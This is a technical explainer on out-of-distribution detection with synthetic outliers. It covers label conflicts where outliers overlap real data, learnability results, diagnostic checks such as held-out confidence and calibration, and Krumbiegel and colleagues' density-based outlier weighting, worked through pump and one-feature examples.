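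A perfect match between p and q can be the best case or the worst. With Hempstalk and colleagues' correction, it means the fitted density is already right. But if a detector thresholds confidence at 1/2, its confidence is 1/(1 + r) for every input, so it accepts everything if r is below 1 and rejects everything if r is above 1. Zhou and colleagues exclude this case by assumption in their proofs.

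### How the ratio becomes a blur

The argument that overlap is harmless assumes that the classifier learns the ratio. But a real classifier trains on a limited number of points, and in an overlap, the labels near any input are a random mixture.

With 1,000 outliers for the pump, an ideal detector with a threshold of 1/2 accepts every normal reading. A detector that copies the label of the nearest training point rejects about 16% of them, because the nearest point is an outlier that often. A majority vote among the 15 nearest points in the same data would reject only about 1 in 1,000, at least away from the edges of the band, because it averages out the conflicting labels that the nearest-neighbour detector memorises. A large neural network can also memorise individual labels if it trains for too long, and Zhou and colleagues list overfitting among the practical difficulties of their own method.

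Averaging requires training points from a wider area. This does no harm in the middle of the band, where p/q is constant, but near the edge it mixes normal readings with the outliers beyond. More outliers in the overlap make the labels noisier, which requires more averaging, so the detector needs more data to locate the edge equally well.

Overlap also reduces how much a misplaced boundary raises the classification error. In the one-feature example with r = 1, the ideal boundary at ±1.66 gives an error of 21.4%, and boundaries at ±1.40 and ±1.96 both give about 22.1%. The error changes little because the two labels are almost equally common near ±1.66, so either one is right about half the time there. However, the boundary at ±1.40 rejects 16% of ID data, while the one at ±1.96 rejects 5%. A test set of 1,000 ID inputs and 1,000 outliers would often be too small to show that either boundary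 is worse than the ideal one.

Steinwart and colleagues' bound on the misplaced region depends on how much of the reference distribution lies where h is close to ρ. In the one-feature example, h falls smoothly through ρ, and the bound is proportional to the square root of the excess error, meaning the error above the minimum. Cutting the excess error by a factor of 100 therefore shrinks the bound only tenfold. In the pump example, the ratio drops from 5.26 to 0 at the edge of the band and never comes close to 1, so the bound shrinks in direct proportion to the excess error. Overlap therefore distorts the boundary most where ID data thin out gradually and the outliers are about as dense as the data.

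A classifier may also be too simple to represent the ratio. Logistic regression sets the logarithm of the odds to a weighted sum of its inputs. If it receives only x in the one-feature example, the best it can do with equal numbers of ID samples and outliers is a confidence of 0.5 everywhere, because both distributions are symmetric around zero. If it also receives x², it can represent the ideal answer exactly between −5 and 5:

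ln(c/(1 − c)) = 1.38 − x²/2

Neural networks are far more flexible than this, but a network that can't fit a sharp change in the ratio still makes errors beyond the overlap, because it can't lower its confidence in one place without lowering it nearby.

With enough data, some detectors can learn the level set even where real data and synthetic outliers overlap. Steinwart and colleagues prove that their support vector machine approaches the lowest possible error as the amount of data grows, and Zhou and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks, with the error falling at the best achievable rate. These guarantees don't make the level set the right target, though, and they are little help to someone with 1,000 readings and a threshold fixed at 1/2.

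### What outlier exposure does to class probabilities

Under outlier exposure, a conflict changes the class probabilities themselves. Let P(k|x) be the true probability that an ID input at x belongs to class k. The outlier term has the same effect as spreading each outlier's label evenly over the K classes, so the ideal output is a weighted average:

f_k(x) = a(x) P(k|x) + (1 − a(x))/K, where a(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + λ q(x))

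The factor a(x) is the confidence formula with λ in place of r, because this loss averages over the outliers before applying the weight.

With ten classes and λ = 0.5, a is 2/3 for a photograph that unmistakably shows a horse if ID data and outliers are equally dense around it. The ideal classifier then gives "horse" a probability of 0.70 and each other class 0.03. If outliers are ten times as dense as ID data, "horse" gets 0.25 and each other class gets 0.08. In the second case, the detector would probably reject the photograph, even though "horse" is still the most likely class.

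In the ideal case, outlier exposure never changes which class gets the highest probability, so a conflict lowers the ID score without lowering accuracy. With finite data, a conflict can also lower accuracy, because it narrows the gap between the class probabilities. If an input has a 55% chance of being a horse and a 45% chance of being a deer, a = 1/6 shrinks the difference from 10 percentage points to less than 2. Small estimation errors can then reverse the order of the two classes.

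The resulting score also mixes two kinds of uncertainty. A clear horse photograph scores 0.55 when λ q(x) equals p(x), and so does an ID photograph with no outliers nearby if the classifier correctly assigns a 55% probability to horse. From the largest class probability alone, a user can't tell whether the animal is ambiguous or similar images were labelled as outliers in training. Adding an extra class for outliers avoids this problem in principle. The extra class receives the probability r q(x)/(p(x) + r q(x)), and the other classes share the rest in their true proportions, so dividing each by their sum recovers P(k|x).

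### Overlap in the theory of learnability

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known of the theoretical results that seem to rule out learning whenever distributions overlap. Its results concern a different overlap from the one between real in-distribution data and synthetic outliers.

Fang and colleagues study a learner that trains only on ID data and is tested on a mixture of ID and real OOD inputs in an unknown proportion. They call detection learnable for a family of such problems if a single algorithm's error on every problem in the family approaches the lowest that the available classifiers can achieve as the ID training data grows. They define overlap as a region of positive size where both the ID and the real OOD density are above zero.

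In the one-feature example, the ID training data can't determine the best rule, because they are the same however common real OOD inputs are at test time. Suppose that real OOD inputs are uniform between −5 and 5. If they make up 1 in 11 test inputs, the best rule accepts everything within ±2.72 and makes errors on 5.5% of inputs. If they make up 10 in 11, the best rule rejects everything and makes errors on 9.1%, while the first rule would make errors on 49%.

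Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable when three conditions hold together:

- The family contains a problem in which ID and OOD data overlap.
- It allows the OOD share of the test data to take any value from zero up to, but not including, one.
- The available classifiers include some with almost no error on that problem's ID data and some with almost no error on its OOD data, though not necessarily the same ones.

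With a single ID class, rules that accept everything or reject everything meet the third condition. Fang and colleagues prove that in this case, detection isn't learnable for standard fully connected networks or for several common detection scores when ID and OOD data overlap. With more than one class, the condition can fail, because no classifier is perfect on ID data whose classes overlap. They conjecture that detection may be learnable in some of these cases. They also prove that detection isn't always learnable even when ID and OOD data don't overlap.

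Whether the theorem's conditions hold depends on the real OOD inputs, not on overlap between ID data and synthetic outliers. The theorem still applies to the finished detector if the generator works from ID data alone, because the generator is then part of the learning algorithm. In the pump example, ID and OOD data overlap if a worn part sometimes gives normal readings and don't overlap if every fault lies outside the band, regardless of how many synthetic outliers the engineer adds or where they fall. The theorem doesn't cover outlier exposure with images from the web, because the learner then receives data that are not ID.

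Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the analysis to AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of OOD inputs. They again found that detection is not learnable if the family includes every possible pair of ID and OOD distributions. The best ranking orders inputs by p/q, so it still depends on the real OOD density q, which ID training data don't reveal.

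The first result changes when the OOD share is fixed and known in advance. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that overlap doesn't always prevent learning in that case. Some error remains, because even the best possible detector can't tell which distribution produced an input in the overlap. They also question whether that error always matters, because the main model may correctly handle an OOD input that lies in a dense part of the ID data and far from any class boundary.

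In synthetic training, the engineer chooses r and can sample from q at will, and so has information that Fang and colleagues' learner lacks. Separating ID data from synthetic outliers is then an ordinary classification problem with a known mixture, and the guarantees of Steinwart and colleagues apply. With enough data, a suitable classifier will find the boundary p(x) = r q(x), including any part that runs through the middle of the ID data.

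## How can the conflict be noticed, and how much does it cost?

An engineer can look for a label conflict before the pump has ever failed, because much of the evidence is in the normal readings, the synthetic outliers and the detector's confidence on both. Only the later checks require real faults.

### Confidence on held-out readings

The cheapest check is to keep some normal readings out of training and see what confidence they receive. Suppose the engineer holds back 200 readings and the detector gives nearly all of them about 0.84. The formula for the ideal confidence turns this shortfall into a count:

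r q(x) / p(x) = (1 − c(x)) / c(x)

At a confidence of 0.84, there are 0.19 synthetic outliers per ID sample near x, or 190 outliers for every 1,000 readings, which is how many landed in the band.

This check needs new readings, because a detector can memorise the ones it was trained on. For example, the detector that copies the nearest training label gets every training reading right but rejects about 16% of new ones.

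An average can hide a local conflict. If ten of the 200 readings score 0.1 and the other 190 score 0.99, the mean is still about 0.95, and those ten may all come from one operating mode. The engineer should therefore look at the lowest scores, and at each class or operating mode separately.

Low confidence can come from wrongly labeled outliers or from a classifier that is too simple for the data. Confidence can also be high despite wrong labels, because a gap in the training readings, such as the missing cold starts, is usually in the held-out readings too.

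Under outlier exposure, the classifier should be compared with the same classifier trained without outliers, because some photographs are ambiguous anyway. The comparison should include ID inputs that look unusual. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that a standard image classifier did worse on familiar classes in changed conditions after outlier exposure than after ordinary training. Outlier exposure improved the detection of new classes on most of the paper's benchmarks, so detection scores alone would not have shown this decline. The paper's explanation is that the loss trains the classifier to be uncertain over a large set of inputs, which can do harm even without a label conflict.

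### Distance to the nearest real reading

The next check needs no detector. The engineer measures the distance from each real reading to the nearest other real reading, and from each synthetic outlier to the nearest real reading. An outlier that is as close to the real readings as they are to each other is suspect.

Here is the calculation on invented numbers. Six normal readings, written as (speed, current), are (2.0, 2.0), (2.6, 2.8), (3.0, 2.5), (4.2, 4.1), (5.0, 4.7) and (5.3, 5.1). Their nearest-neighbour distances are 1.0, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, so the median is 0.5 and the largest is 1.0. The generator has produced five outliers:

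| Synthetic outlier | Distance to nearest reading | Inside the band? | Flagged at 0.5 | Flagged at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5.0, 5.3) | 0.36 | yes | yes | yes |
| (3.0, 3.6) | 0.89 | yes | no | yes |
| (5.9, 4.3) | 0.98 | no | no | yes |
| (8.0, 8.3) | 4.19 | yes | no | no |
| (9.0, 1.0) | 5.45 | no | no | no |

A cutoff of 0.5 flags one of the five outliers, and a cutoff of 1.0 flags three. Three outliers do lie in the band, but the larger cutoff finds only two of them. It misses the one at (8.0, 8.3), in a part of the band where the engineer has no readings, and wrongly flags a correctly labelled outlier near the boundary at (5.9, 4.3).

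The check works better with more data. If 1,000 readings fill the band evenly, the median distance from a reading to its nearest neighbour is about 0.065, and about 95 of 1,000 uniform outliers lie that close to a reading. Only half of the real readings are within the median distance of another reading, so doubling the count gives an estimate of 190 outliers inside the band. A cutoff at the 95th percentile, about 0.13, catches roughly 180 of those 190 without doubling, along with about 15 correctly labelled outliers just outside the band.

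Distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of how similar two photographs are in content, so it makes more sense to measure distances between a network's internal features. Zheng and colleagues plotted such features in two dimensions for a network trained on CIFAR-10, and the generated outliers overlapped the real images. Such a plot is useful for a first look, but reducing many features to two dimensions distorts distances.

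*RODEO* (2025), which generates outliers to suit each dataset, reports a related measure called coverage, the share of real samples that have at least one generated sample in their neighbourhood. Coverage was 0.86 on handwritten digits, where the detector's AUROC was 99.4%, and 0.09 on photographs of industrial parts, where AUROC was 61.5%. The digits result shows that a detector can work well when many of its outliers lie close to real data, so a high count is a reason to inspect the outliers rather than proof of damage. The datasets differ in difficulty, so the comparison doesn't show that closeness helps.

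Inspecting the synthetic outliers by hand often gives the most direct evidence of a conflict. If a person looks at 200 random outliers and finds in-distribution content in 20, the true share is probably between 6% and 15%. Ilyas and colleagues used an image editor that sometimes replaced a car with another car, and they reviewed part of their corrected labels by hand. They report that after they restored the in-distribution labels of the failed edits, they had 11% fewer outliers than attempted edits.

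### Calibration, and why the same generator makes a poor judge

The result of a calibration check depends on where the test outliers come from.

The engineer first tests the pump detector that scores every reading in the band 0.84 and everything else 0. The test uses 1,000 new normal readings and 1,000 new outliers from the same generator. About 190 of the outliers fall in the band, so 1,000 of the 1,190 inputs that score 0.84 are normal (84%), and calibration looks perfect. AUROC is 0.905 because the 190 outliers tie with the normal readings.

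With 1,000 real faults outside the band instead, AUROC rises to 1, because the conflict lowered all the normal scores together without pushing any below the score of a fault. But the detector is underconfident by 0.16 on every normal reading.

The synthetic test therefore hides the underconfidence, because its outliers repeat the wrong labels that caused it. An engineer who chooses a detector by its accuracy on this test may even choose a useless one. With 6,000 outliers and 1,000 normal readings, a detector that rejects everything is right on 6,000 of the 7,000 inputs, while one that accepts exactly the readings in the band is right on about 5,860.

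Steinbuss and Böhm compared how well detectors identify artificial and genuine outliers. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between predicted and true labels, which is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0 for guessing. The average was 0.38 on artificial outliers and 0.21 on genuine ones. When the artificial outliers were drawn uniformly from a box, it was 0.65. Steinbuss and Böhm think the scores were higher mainly because most artificial outliers are much easier to identify. They still suggest testing with uniform outliers when nobody knows what real ones look like. Such a test may help to compare two detectors, but its score is a poor estimate of how well either will do in use.

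One precaution is to train and test on different kinds of outlier. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) sorts its OOD datasets into a near and a far group and always takes the training outliers from the group it doesn't use for testing. Similarly, an engineer with two generators can train on outliers from one and test on outliers from the other. This removes the advantage of having seen the same kind of outlier in training, but both generators may still place outliers in the band.

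Real test data can also have wrong labels. *COSTARR* (2025), which proposes a method for recognising unknown classes, points out that contamination, meaning ID samples among the test outliers, lowers the AUROC of even a perfect detector. If 20% of the test outliers are really ID, such a detector gets an AUROC of 0.90 and an FPR95 of 19%. The paper's main results exclude datasets with more than 20% contamination. The benchmark in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* instead sorts the images in its mixed test sets by their true categories.

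Even with clean test data, one ranking metric can improve while another gets worse. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compared its method with plain outlier exposure, using 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 others as training outliers. Its method improved FPR95 from 69.17% to 63.57% but lowered AUROC from 85.78% to 80.78%. FPR95 measures performance at a single threshold, while AUROC summarizes it across all thresholds, so a report on suspected damage should include both, along with calibration.

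### Precision near the boundary

Precision over a whole test set depends heavily on easy cases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the engineer has 1,000 normal readings and 1,000 real faults, and that 100 of each lie within 0.1 units of the edge of the band. Near the edge, the detector accepts 60 of the normal readings and 60 of the faults, which is no better than chance. It classifies all the other inputs correctly. Its precision is 960 out of 1,020, or 94%, overall, but only 50% near the edge.

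The detector also rejected 40 normal readings near the edge. Mislabelled outliers mostly make a detector reject ID inputs, while too few outliers near the edge often make it accept faults. A detector that makes both kinds of mistake may have both problems, or too little data to locate the edge.

This check needs real faults near the boundary, which are usually unavailable. To look for some, the engineer can ask an expert to judge inputs from normal use that receive a confidence between, say, 0.3 and 0.7. If faults are rare, the expert may have to review many normal cases to find any.

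### Changing the number of outliers

The last check is to retrain the detector with different values of r. In an overlap, the ideal odds of ID to OOD are inversely proportional to r, so halving the number of outliers doubles the odds. Where there are no outliers, r has no effect. In the pump's band, the ideal confidence is 0.91 with 500 outliers, 0.84 with 1,000, 0.72 with 2,000 and 0.57 with 4,000. If the engineer had drawn all the outliers from outside the band, the ideal confidence there would stay at 1.

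If held-out confidence follows this pattern, the detector can't separate some outliers from normal readings. The engineer can't tell from the pattern alone whether the labels are wrong or the classifier is too simple, but trying a more flexible classifier may show which. The retraining has to change the outliers' total weight in the loss, not just their number.

Ilyas and colleagues varied the proportion of synthetic outliers in their street scenes. They kept the number of images at 10,702 and changed how many of the edited images they used, with the original scenes making up the rest. The scores are average precision in percent, with ordinary road users as the ID objects:

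| Edited images used | ID objects | Unusual objects, LostAndFound | Unusual objects, RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.4 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| 25% | 40.0 | 29.9 | 26.1 |
| 50% | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.2 |
| 70% | 39.2 | 31.0 | 25.5 |
| 100% | 38.7 | 32.2 | 26.0 |

Using a quarter of the edited images gave most of the benefit and barely lowered the ID score. With more edited images, the ID score kept falling while one of the two outlier scores stopped improving.

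Missing examples, rather than label conflict, probably explain much of the ID decline. The team had already restored the failed edits that it could find, and each successful edit removes a real object from the training data. Bicycles and trailers, which are rare and which the editor replaced, lost more than three points each. Buses are also rare, but the editor never replaced them, and they lost only 0.7 points. An engineer who wants to isolate the effect of r should therefore keep the real data fixed.

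### What wrong labels cost

Zheng and colleagues tested most directly how much the conflict harms detection. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using outlier exposure with collected images as outliers. They mixed real ID images into the outlier set in varying proportions. FPR95 was 35.70% with no ID images in the outlier set and 64.21% when ID images made up 75% of it.

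Linear interpolation between these two values would give a drop of just under four points at 10% contamination. However, the description of the experiment includes only the two endpoints, so the actual drop at low levels could be larger or smaller. It also doesn't specify whether the outlier set stayed the same size. If it did, the run with 75% contamination had only a quarter as many correctly labelled outliers, and some of the drop may come from having fewer of them.

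The result is worse than the ideal theory predicts. Suppose the contaminating images follow the ID distribution, the correctly labelled outliers don't overlap with it, and λ is 0.5. With 75% contamination, the ideal classifier gives an unmistakable ID photograph a top class probability of 0.73 instead of 1. The same shrinkage applies to every ID input, so their order doesn't change, and they still score above any outlier with near-uniform class probabilities. FPR95 should therefore barely change. It nearly doubled, which suggests that the increase comes from factors the theory leaves out, such as limited data, imperfect training, and test inputs unlike any of the training outliers.

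The experiment used collected images, and the mislabelled ones were genuine ID photographs. A synthetic outlier in the same region as real ID data may carry visible traces of the generator, which a network can use to tell the two apart. Detection on real inputs might then suffer less, though the detector would be learning to recognise the generator.

Two newer studies each make a single comparison instead of testing a series of contamination levels. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses real photographs from Tiny-ImageNet as outliers, and these include some of the ID classes. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, a classifier trained without outliers had an FPR95 of 46.03% and an AUROC of 92.89%. Plain outlier exposure on the uncleaned set gave 50.53% and 88.93%, so the contaminated outliers appear to have been worse than none, although the two results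 come from separate comparisons that may differ in other settings. The paper also suggests a second cause, that the network learns superficial differences between the two datasets instead of their content.

Ilyas and colleagues raised average precision for cars by 3.7 points by restoring failed edits. This gain measures how much real generator errors in synthetic outliers had lowered performance, but at only one level of contamination.

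### Eleven generators on tabular data

Steinbuss and Böhm compared generators that place outliers at very different distances from the data, though they didn't control the share of wrong labels. They tested 11 generators and three kinds of support vector machine on 16 tables with 5 to 166 features. Each detector trained on 70% of the normal samples and, where the generator allowed it, an equal number of artificial outliers. They repeated every run 20 times. The Matthews coefficient suits the question because it is calculated from final decisions, so a detector that rejects too many normal samples scores lower even if it ranks inputs well.

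| How the generator places training outliers | Median score |
|---|---|
| Normal distribution fitted to the data, features treated as independent | 0.49 |
| Each feature drawn from its own recorded values | 0.34 |
| Evenly over the space (three versions) | 0.21 |
| Real samples moved by a small amount of noise | 0.00 |
| More than three standard deviations out in every feature | 0.00 |

The best generator's outliers overlap heavily with the real data, which fits the argument that a classifier can use overlap to find dense regions. Two other generators scored zero. Steinbuss and Böhm think that one placed its outliers too far out in the tails to be useful. They suggest that the other, the noise method, may have placed its outliers too close to real samples or covered the surrounding space unevenly. Outliers too close to real samples would be a label conflict, but the experiment doesn't separate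 the two explanations.

Evenly spread outliers did less than half as well as the best generator, and only one of the more specialised methods performed at the same level. Evenly spread outliers also did worse as the number of features grew, as expected if near misses become rare, but the best generator did not.

These scores average results on artificial and genuine test outliers, so the ranking for genuine outliers alone could differ. Scores varied even more by table than by generator, with medians from 0.67 on one table to 0.00 on another. The kind of classifier made little difference on average. Steinbuss and Böhm therefore advise choosing a generator to suit the data and the classifier, rather than using their best one in every case.

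## Does giving conflicting outliers less weight help?

Krumbiegel and colleagues propose handling label conflicts by reducing the weight of synthetic outliers that land among in-distribution data, while keeping the same generator instead of looking for a better one. Outliers far from the data get full weight in training, and those in the middle of it get none. Hendrycks and colleagues had tried nearly the opposite, giving difficult outliers more weight.

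The work grew out of Tyree's *Prudent Response Surface Models* (2023), a master's thesis about cheap statistical models that approximate slow simulations. Scientists fit such a model to as few simulation runs as they can, which means they may later use it on inputs the runs didn't cover. Tyree wanted every prediction to come with a numerical confidence that later analysis could use. A detector that only ranks inputs correctly isn't enough for that.

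### Calculating the weights

Krumbiegel and colleagues imagine an input domain, a distribution of all meaningful inputs, both ID and OOD. The real samples come first, and a synthetic outlier that later falls in an area they cover gets less weight. Real samples take priority because some outliers may be ID inputs with the wrong label.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Estimate the density of the ID data, f_ID, and the density of the synthetic outliers, f_OOD.
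2. Give each outlier x the weight w(x) = 1 − f_ID(x) / max(f_ID(x), f_OOD(x)).
3. Multiply the outlier's training loss by w(x).

The weight is 1 where there are no ID data and 0 wherever ID data are at least as dense as the outliers. If the outliers are four times as dense as the ID data, the weight is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Krumbiegel and colleagues don't specify how training uses the weights, but the usual way is to multiply each outlier's loss by its weight. Keeping each outlier with probability w(x) instead would give the same loss on average.

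They call the fraction f_ID/max(f_ID, f_OOD) the ID sample weight, but don't say whether it also scales the loss of real samples. The calculations below keep real samples at full weight, which fits the aim of prioritizing them.

In the pump's band, ID readings are 5.26 times as dense as the outliers, so every outlier there gets a weight of 0. Outside the band there are no ID readings, so every outlier gets a weight of 1. This removes the 190 mislabelled outliers from training and keeps the other 810, which raises the ideal confidence in the band from 0.84 to 1. The same happens with 6,000 outliers, where the unweighted detector rejected every normal reading.

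The formula also gives the right answer when every possible input is ID. If the real data and the outliers both cover the whole space evenly, the two densities are equal and every outlier has a weight of 0. The classifier is then trained only on ID labels and learns to accept everything.

### Where the boundary moves

The pump is an easy case because the density of its data drops abruptly to zero at the edge of the band. In the one-feature example, with standard normal ID data and uniform outliers between −5 and 5, the data thin out gradually. Krumbiegel and colleagues give no worked example of this kind, but the result follows from their formula and the ideal confidence derived earlier.

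With weights, the outliers near x contribute r q(x) w(x) to the loss instead of r q(x). Where p(x) is smaller than q(x),

q(x) w(x) = q(x) · (1 − p(x)/q(x)) = q(x) − p(x)

The weights therefore subtract the ID density from the outlier density, and where p(x) is larger than q(x), nothing remains. (Positive-unlabelled learning makes a similar subtraction, but scales it by an estimate of how many of the outliers are really ID.) The ideal confidence becomes

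c(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + r (q(x) − p(x))) where p(x) < q(x), and 1 elsewhere

With one outlier per ID sample, the upper line simplifies to p(x)/q(x). The boundary at a confidence of 1/2 lies where p(x) is half of q(x), or 0.05:

0.399 · exp(−x²/2) = 0.05, so x² = 2 ln(7.98) = 4.15 and x = ±2.04

Without weights, the decision boundary was at ±1.66. With weights, the detector rejects 4.2% of in-distribution data instead of 9.6%, but it accepts 41% of the uniform outliers instead of 33%. Its confidence at the centre rises from 0.80 to 1.

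Whether this is an improvement depends on what the additional accepted outliers are. If they are valid inputs with wrong labels, accepting them does no harm. If they represent real faults, and faults are as common as normal inputs, the total error rises slightly, from 21.4% to 22.5%. The formula always resolves a conflict in favour of the ID label, which amounts to assuming the first case. An engineer who has records of worn parts with normal readings shouldn't give those records less weight, because they are real evidence that a normal reading doesn't rule out a fault.

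The weights also reduce the damage from a badly chosen number of outliers. The unweighted boundary lies where p(x) = r q(x), so it closes in on the centre as r grows. The weighted boundary lies where

p(x) = q(x) · r/(1 + r)

and r/(1 + r) is always below 1. However many outliers the engineer adds, the ideal detector still accepts every input at which ID data are at least as dense as the outliers. With ten outliers per ID sample, the unweighted detector rejected everything between −5 and 5. The weighted one puts its boundary at ±1.72 and rejects 8.5% of ID data.

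These figures assume that the outliers' total influence on the loss shrinks with their weights. An engineer might instead divide the outlier loss by the sum of the weights, which restores their total influence. In the example with r = 1, the remaining outliers then count 1.75 times as much, the boundary moves back to ±1.92, and the detector rejects 5.5% of ID data.

The higher confidence comes with a coarser ranking. Every input within ±1.66 now has the same confidence of 1, so the detector no longer distinguishes a typical input from a moderately unusual one. If the test outliers are uniform too, these ties lower the ideal AUROC from 0.84 to 0.81. If all real faults lie beyond ±1.66, the ties don't affect the AUROC.

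### With and without rescaling

In the 2025 version of the paper, Tyree and colleagues rescale the densities of the ID data, the outliers and the input domain before applying the formula, so that the input-domain density is at least as high as the other two. The 2026 version by Krumbiegel and colleagues uses the same formula without rescaling. The weight depends only on the ratio of f_ID to f_OOD, which rescaling can change, so omitting this step can change the weight.

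The 2025 version doesn't give the scaling factors. For their tests, Tyree and colleagues assume that the outliers follow the same distribution as the input domain, so a natural reading is that one enlarges the outlier density until it just covers the ID density. In the one-feature example, this means multiplying q by 3.99, from 0.1 to 0.399. The weight becomes

w(x) = 1 − 0.399 · exp(−x²/2) / 0.399 = 1 − exp(−x²/2)

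The enlarged density serves only to calculate the weights, and the outliers in the training set still have a density of 0.1. With r = 1, the boundary lies where p(x) = 0.1 · w(x):

0.399 · exp(−x²/2) = 0.1 · (1 − exp(−x²/2)), so exp(−x²/2) = 0.200 and x = ±1.79

| Weights | Boundary, r = 1 | ID data rejected, r = 1 | Outliers accepted, r = 1 | ID data rejected, r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ±1.66 | 9.6% | 33% | all |
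| With rescaling | ±1.79 | 7.3% | 36% | 41% |
| Without rescaling | ±2.04 | 4.2% | 41% | 8.5% |

On this reading, rescaling removes most of the benefit. An outlier's weight falls to 0 only at the peak of the ID density, so some of the conflict remains everywhere else. Rescaling also removes the protection against a large r, because even small weights add up when there are enough outliers.

For the pump, both versions give the same weights if readings fill the band evenly. But suppose readings are 20 times as dense as the outliers at the pump's usual speed and only twice as dense at speeds it rarely uses. Without rescaling, outliers in the band have a weight of 0 at both. With rescaling, outliers at the rare speeds have a weight of 1 − 2/20 = 0.9, so with r = 1 the ideal confidence there is 0.69, barely above the 0.67 of an unweighted detector. Rescaling mostly protects common inputs, even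 though rare inputs need more protection.

The 2026 text still includes a step to calculate the density of the input domain, although the formula without rescaling never uses it. Rescaling may therefore have been left out of the description but kept in the method. The published description of the phepy package doesn't clarify this either, since it covers the toy problems, the detector interface and the plots but no weighting function. Anyone implementing the scheme has to choose whether to rescale, and the version without rescaling serves the purpose of the weights better.

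### Estimating the densities

The outlier density is easy to calculate if the generator draws from a box or a normal distribution. The ID density is harder because the engineer has only samples. Krumbiegel and colleagues suggest fitting a distribution to them or using a stand-in, such as an auto-encoder's reconstruction error.

Kernel density estimation places a small bump on every sample and adds the bumps up, so it needs no assumption about the overall shape of the data. The width of the bumps, called the bandwidth, determines how far the estimate spreads past the edge of the data.

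A bandwidth that is too large removes the outliers that mark the boundary. For example, the pump outlier at speed 5 and current 6.3 is correctly labelled and lies 0.3 units above the band. If readings fill the band evenly and the bumps are normal curves with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average estimate gives this outlier a weight of 0.91. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the estimated ID density there exceeds the outlier density, so the weight is 0. Every other outlier this close to the band also gets a weight of 0, which leaves the detector with fewer examples showing where normal operation ends.

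Underestimating the ID density is less serious than overestimating it. Mislabelled outliers keep some of their weight, so the conflict persists, but at worst the result is an ordinary unweighted detector. A fairly small bandwidth therefore seems wise, although one that is far too small leaves gaps between the real samples where outliers keep their full weight.

With many features, samples are too far apart for kernel estimates to be reliable. Generative models can estimate densities for photographs, but errors in these estimates can matter. *Forte* (2024), a paper on detecting atypical images, cites earlier findings that such errors can give OOD inputs likelihoods consistent with ID data. If the weights come from such a model, outliers with such likelihoods lose their weight, so the classifier isn't trained to reject them and may repeat the density model's mistake.

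Reconstruction error avoids this difficulty by reducing each input to a single number. For the pump, the number could be the difference between speed and current. The engineer compares how often each difference occurs among real readings and among outliers, which takes far less data than estimating a density in many dimensions. All inputs with the same error get the same weight, so the weighting works only as well as the auto-encoder captures what normal data have in common.

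That idea can fill gaps in the training data, correctly or not. Earlier, a check based on distance to the nearest reading missed a mislabelled outlier at (8.0, 8.3) because the engineer had no readings nearby. The outlier's speed and current differ by only 0.3, so weighting by reconstruction error would correctly give it a weight of 0. But if a safety limit keeps the pump below speed 7, the outlier is labelled correctly and shouldn't have a weight of 0.

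Neither method solves the problem of missing cold starts. If speed and current differ more in a cold start than in any of the summer readings, a synthetic outlier among the cold starts keeps its full weight.

### Results on the toy problems

The 2025 version contains the only direct comparison between weighted and unweighted outliers. Tyree and colleagues trained a small neural network with the default settings of scikit-learn, a Python library, on each of their three toy problems. They used either uniform outliers or outliers made by the fast gradient sign method using random step lengths.

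The main measure here is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Recall is the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts. Tyree and colleagues add up confidences instead of counting accepted inputs, so an ID input with a confidence of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a correct answer. They treat as ID both the points within two standard deviations of the line or circle and the haystack points that share the constant value.

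| Outliers | Problem | F1 without → with weights | Precision without → with weights | AUROC without → with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Line | 0.751 → 0.777 | 0.702 → 0.719 | 0.973 → 0.981 |
| Uniform | Circle | 0.460 → 0.471 | 0.316 → 0.321 | 0.964 → 0.964 |
| Uniform | Haystack | 0.020 → 0.020 | 0.010 → 0.010 | 0.547 → 0.548 |
| Gradient-made | Line | 0.830 → 0.842 | 0.810 → 0.819 | 1.000 → 0.999 |
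| Gradient-made | Circle | 0.512 → 0.488 | 0.383 → 0.352 | 0.979 → 0.976 |
| Gradient-made | Haystack | 0.297 → 0.219 | 0.174 → 0.123 | 0.993 → 0.994 |

The largest gain in F1 is 0.026, and the largest loss is 0.078. The results have no error ranges, so a difference of 0.01 could easily be due to chance.

The weights made the detector more confident on ID inputs in all four cases, as the theory predicts. Recall, calculated from precision and F1, is here the detector's average confidence on ID test points. With uniform outliers, recall rose from about 0.81 to 0.85 on the line and from about 0.85 to 0.88 on the circle. With gradient-made outliers, it rose from about 0.85 to 0.87 on the line and from about 0.77 to 0.80 on the circle. On the circle with gradient-made outliers, however, the detector also became more confident on OOD inputs, and F1 fell.

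The gains may be small because there was little conflict to remove. On the circle, a detector that ranked inputs no better than chance had a precision of 0.056, which suggests that about 6% of the test points are ID. If uniform outliers are distributed like the test points, about one in 18 of them conflicts with ID data, compared with one in five for the pump. With equal numbers of ID samples and outliers, the ideal confidence would then average around 0.95 even without weights. The actual average was about 0.85, so much of the shortfall probably arose because the network couldn't fit the circle closely, which weights don't fix. A tougher test would use problems in which ID data fill a fifth or half of the space, or add many more outliers.

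In another respect, the test favored weighting, because Tyree and colleagues derived the weights from the reconstruction errors of their reference detector, which they built from the known shape of the data. An engineer with real data has no such reference, so the weights would be less accurate.

The haystack gave the worst result even with this advantage. Tyree and colleagues attribute this to the bandwidth of their kernel density estimate. They fitted the estimate to the reconstruction errors using triangular bumps of a fixed width, and the result was too smooth for the haystack's strict boundary.

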